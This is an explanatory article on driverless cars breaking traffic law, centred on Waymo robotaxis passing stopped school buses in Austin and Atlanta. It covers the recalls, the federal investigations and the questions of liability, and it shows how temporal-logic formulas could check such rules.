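Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. These are the best-documented traffic violations by driverless cars, partly because Austin's buses carry cameras that record any vehicle passing them. The reported cases involved no crash, so a rule that checks only for collisions would not have flagged them.

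Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). State laws differ on wider roads.

### The school buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already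 happened.

In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a school bus since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon hours when children travel. Waymo declined, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*.

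On 10 December, Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall doesn't have to take cars off the road, and Waymo had already made the repair. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

Violations continued after the update, but the early evidence is weaker than some reports suggest. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports at least five violations after 17 November, but the district's letter starts that count on 5 November, when the update was only beginning to reach the cars. Some of the five may therefore have involved the old software.

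That doesn't explain the later cases. On 19 December, a car in Austin moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The district reported two more incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. According to a trade-press report reprinted by the Oregon Legislature, Waymo also spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses, and two or three more violations followed.

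On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

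Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after, most would have happened after it, even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three quarters. Waymo's reply is also limited, because schools close for the summer and a car can break the law without receiving a citation. Waymo's recall report, for example, includes an event on 22 September that led to no citation.

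The published counts cover different dates and measure different things. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

| Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Violations in Austin since the school year began | 19 |
| 10 December 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the defect, from 25 September to 14 November | 12 |
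| Mid-January 2026 | Violations in Austin, according to School Transportation News | At least 24 |
| 29 January 2026 | Violations in Austin, according to Blad | 23 |
| 29 January 2026 | Violations in Atlanta since May 2025, according to Blad | 9 |
| 6 November 2026 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's filing | 8 |

Reuters still reported 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta in November 2026, but these appear to be the older figures. Austin had recorded 14 violations before 5 November 2025. If NHTSA counted them all, at least 15 others must have happened after the update was complete. The district's public count rose by only four or five between late November and mid-January, so NHTSA probably knows of incidents that the district had not published by then.

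### Stopping and staying stopped

The defect in the recall report concerns cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then set off again too early. Texas law requires drivers both to stop and to remain stopped, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes. A formula can easily leave out the second duty. Let "arrives" be true at the single moment when the car comes within 30 metres of a bus with its signals on. A rule that only requires a stop within five seconds is

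G(arrives ⇒ F[0,5] stopped)

The rule that the car must also stay there is

G(arrives ⇒ F[0,5] (stopped U signals off))

where U is the "until" operator from the first section. The invented trace below shows the difference.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Bus signals | On | On | On | On | On | On |

The car satisfies the first formula because it is standing still after four seconds. It breaks the second because it is moving after eight seconds with the signals still on. Robustness computed from the first formula doesn't reveal the problem. If "stopped" means a speed below 0.5 km/h, this car scores 0.5, and so does a car that waits for the bus to finish.

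If the trigger held for as long as the bus was ahead, the first formula would require the car to stop again after it set off. The formula would then usually detect the violation, but would miss it if the car happened to stop again within five seconds, perhaps at the next junction.

The second formula is incomplete too. Texas also lets drivers proceed when the bus starts moving or its driver signals them to go. An engineer would have to replace "signals off" with a broader predicate, "released", and decide how a car recognises a bus driver's wave.

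### What caused the violations?

Waymo's recall report attributes the defect to a conflict between staying stopped for school buses and not holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict the intentions of other road users. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to make room. Waymo says the later update stopped its cars from putting the aim of making room above staying stopped for the bus.

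This resembles the ranking problem in the fourth section, but the report doesn't show whether Waymo's software contains an explicit ranking, or any written traffic rules. The explanation also may not cover every case. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's count of nine violations goes back to May, and any that happened before the release would have had a different cause.

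Waymo explained the September incident in Atlanta by saying that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign.

On 12 January, a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out, after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, reconstructed the incident from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and drove past after an agent in Michigan answered "No". Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

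A monitor that relied on the remote agent's answer would have missed the violation that the bus's cameras recorded. A more cautious design could make the car wait whenever its sensor data conflicts with the agent's answer, but the NTSB's account doesn't include what the sensors detected.

The three explanations cover different incidents, and two of them rely on Waymo's own account. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the violations that followed the update.

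### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who was running across the road near a primary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), she came from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's slightly different preliminary finding that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed in front of that car. She reported minor injuries.

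Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB also puts the car's speed before braking at 17 mph, but the comparison with a human driver is Waymo's own.

That comparison depends heavily on the reaction time assumed for the human driver. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human who starts braking only about a quarter of a second later than the car would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. The approach speed matters just as much. With the same braking from the same point, a car travelling about 1 mph slower would have stopped just short of her.

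NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour, including whether it kept to the speed limit. A driver who reacts well at 17 mph may still have been going too fast for a street full of children. If Waymo modeled the human driver at the same approach speed as the car, the comparison doesn't test whether that speed was too fast.

### Dark junctions, closed roads and floods

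CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes how Waymo cars stalled and blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. School Transportation News reports that hundreds of cars halted. California law treats a junction with dead traffic lights as an all-way stop, so a driver must stop and then continue when it is safe. A checker needs a progress rule, like the one in the seventh section, to catch a car that never sets off again.

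Waymo has also had repeated trouble with closed roads. It paused its freeway service in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It later resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

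Flooded roads pose a different problem, because a car can drive into deep water without speeding or running a light. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Waymo later recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

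NHTSA has been investigating Tesla since October 2025 over traffic violations by cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. The inquiry covers nearly 2.9 million vehicles, and School Transportation News mentions more than 8,000 potential incidents, which are not confirmed violations. The driver is supposed to supervise the software, so police can still ticket them. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

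### Do driverless cars break the law more often than people?

Waymo's crash figures are good, but most of them come from the company itself. In December 2025, it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

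Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. The US average was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one death in the 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had covered by July 2025.

Crash figures also leave out violations in which nobody is hurt. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. The death rate and the 27,365 deaths in the same nine months imply that Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they make about 13 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 26 million miles in the 13 weeks before Austin's November letter. At the human rate, it would have made about 330 illegal passes in that time, whereas Austin recorded 19.

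This comparison is biased in Waymo's favor, because the 19 violations come from one school district while the miles come from every city it served, including miles driven at night, when few school buses run. Even so, the true total would have to be about 17 times Austin's count to match the estimate for human drivers. The comparison is weak evidence for Waymo's claim that its cars handle school buses better than people.

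The school district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads at school hours until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law", which corresponds to a formula beginning with "always". Waymo answered with a comparison of rates. The district's stricter demand has some justification, because thousands of cars run the same software and repeat the same mistake until someone fixes it. If the correction works, the company can also fix all of them within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

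### Who gets the ticket?

Police in Austin and Atlanta cited Waymo itself for the school-bus violations, with fines of $300 per ticket in Austin. Police in California couldn't cite the company until recently, because state law allowed them to give traffic citations only to a licensed person. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light and found nobody inside to cite, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*.

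Since 1 July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't correct the problem, or if violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, where it operates, how fast it drives and in what weather.

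Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the critique of RSS discussed in the third section, doubts that fines alone would change much. He says in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

It is unclear how many notices police have issued. The most serious known penalty since July was a restriction on Waymo's permit. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all Californian freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The DMV acted even though, according to Waymo, the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.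 California has gone further with Cruise, withdrawing its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

Responsibility for mistakes by remote staff is less settled. California's new regulations set training and qualification standards for these workers, and a state senator has proposed limiting how many cars one person may monitor. Neither measure determines how much blame a remote worker bears for giving a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

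### Could a computer check these standards?

The law elsewhere places responsibility on different people and asks different things of the vehicle.

| Rules | What they require of the vehicle | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| California, regulations of 2026 | Obey traffic law and leave emergency areas when ordered | The manufacturer |
| Shenzhen, regulations of 2022 | Obey traffic law | The owner or manager, if nobody is driving |
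| Germany, Road Traffic Act as amended in 2021 | Obey traffic law, and stop safely if continuing would break it | The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage, and a technical supervisor oversees the vehicle |
| UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 | Obey local traffic rules and cause no foreseeable, preventable collision | Left to national law |
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, with an acceptably low risk of infractions | The authorised company or the licensed operator |

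Some of California's new duties contain their own time limits, which makes them easy to formalise. From October 2026, the state can penalise a company whose vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports. Emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The Los Angeles Times describes a duty on manufacturers to "direct their fleets to leave an identified area within two minutes", which could mean either of these:

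G(order ⇒ F[0,120] instruction sent)

G(order ⇒ F[0,120] outside the area)

A car stuck in a traffic jam can satisfy the first but not the second. Speedway Media takes the duty to mean the second. Even with a time limit in the text, someone still has to decide which event must happen within it.

Shenzhen's regulations apply ordinary traffic law to driverless cars, so a computer can check their compliance about as well as it can check compliance with the Chinese provisions in the second section. The regulations determine who is responsible for a violation, but they don't make vague provisions more precise.

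German law also requires a driverless car to put itself into a safe state if it can continue only by breaking traffic law. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, who can approve it. A car behind the delivery truck in the fourth section would therefore have to wait for approval before crossing the solid line. This duty is harder to check because a recording of the drive isn't enough; the checker must also establish that no lawful way forward existed. Software like the verified planners in the fifth section could search for one, but the result would depend on its assumptions about other road users.

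UN Regulation No. 157, which applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, comes closest to defining a good driver in numbers. Its guidance models a driver who, when another vehicle cuts in, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. A tester can run this model on the same scenario as the car, and if the model avoids the collision, the car should too. Testers can therefore check a car against a human standard, but only in situations someone has modelled, and this model doesn't cover slowing down beside a school. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving more broadly and sent it on for adoption.

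The British standard is the hardest to write as a formula. It resembles the test for careless driving, in which a court asks whether someone drove below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. As with "appropriate" speed in the second section, the court decides afterwards which circumstances mattered. The standard is also higher than average driving, so Waymo's comparisons with ordinary crash rates don't show that its cars would meet it. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

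The other half of the British test, an acceptably low risk of infractions, is easier for a computer to check. It can use formulas to count infractions, and the statistics from the seventh section can put an upper bound on their rate. If the authorities accepted one red-light violation per 10,000 junctions, a company's cars would have to cross about 30,000 representative junctions without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that they met the limit. Someone would still have to choose the acceptable rate and decide whether driving past a stopped school bus should count the same as stopping a few centimetres over a line.
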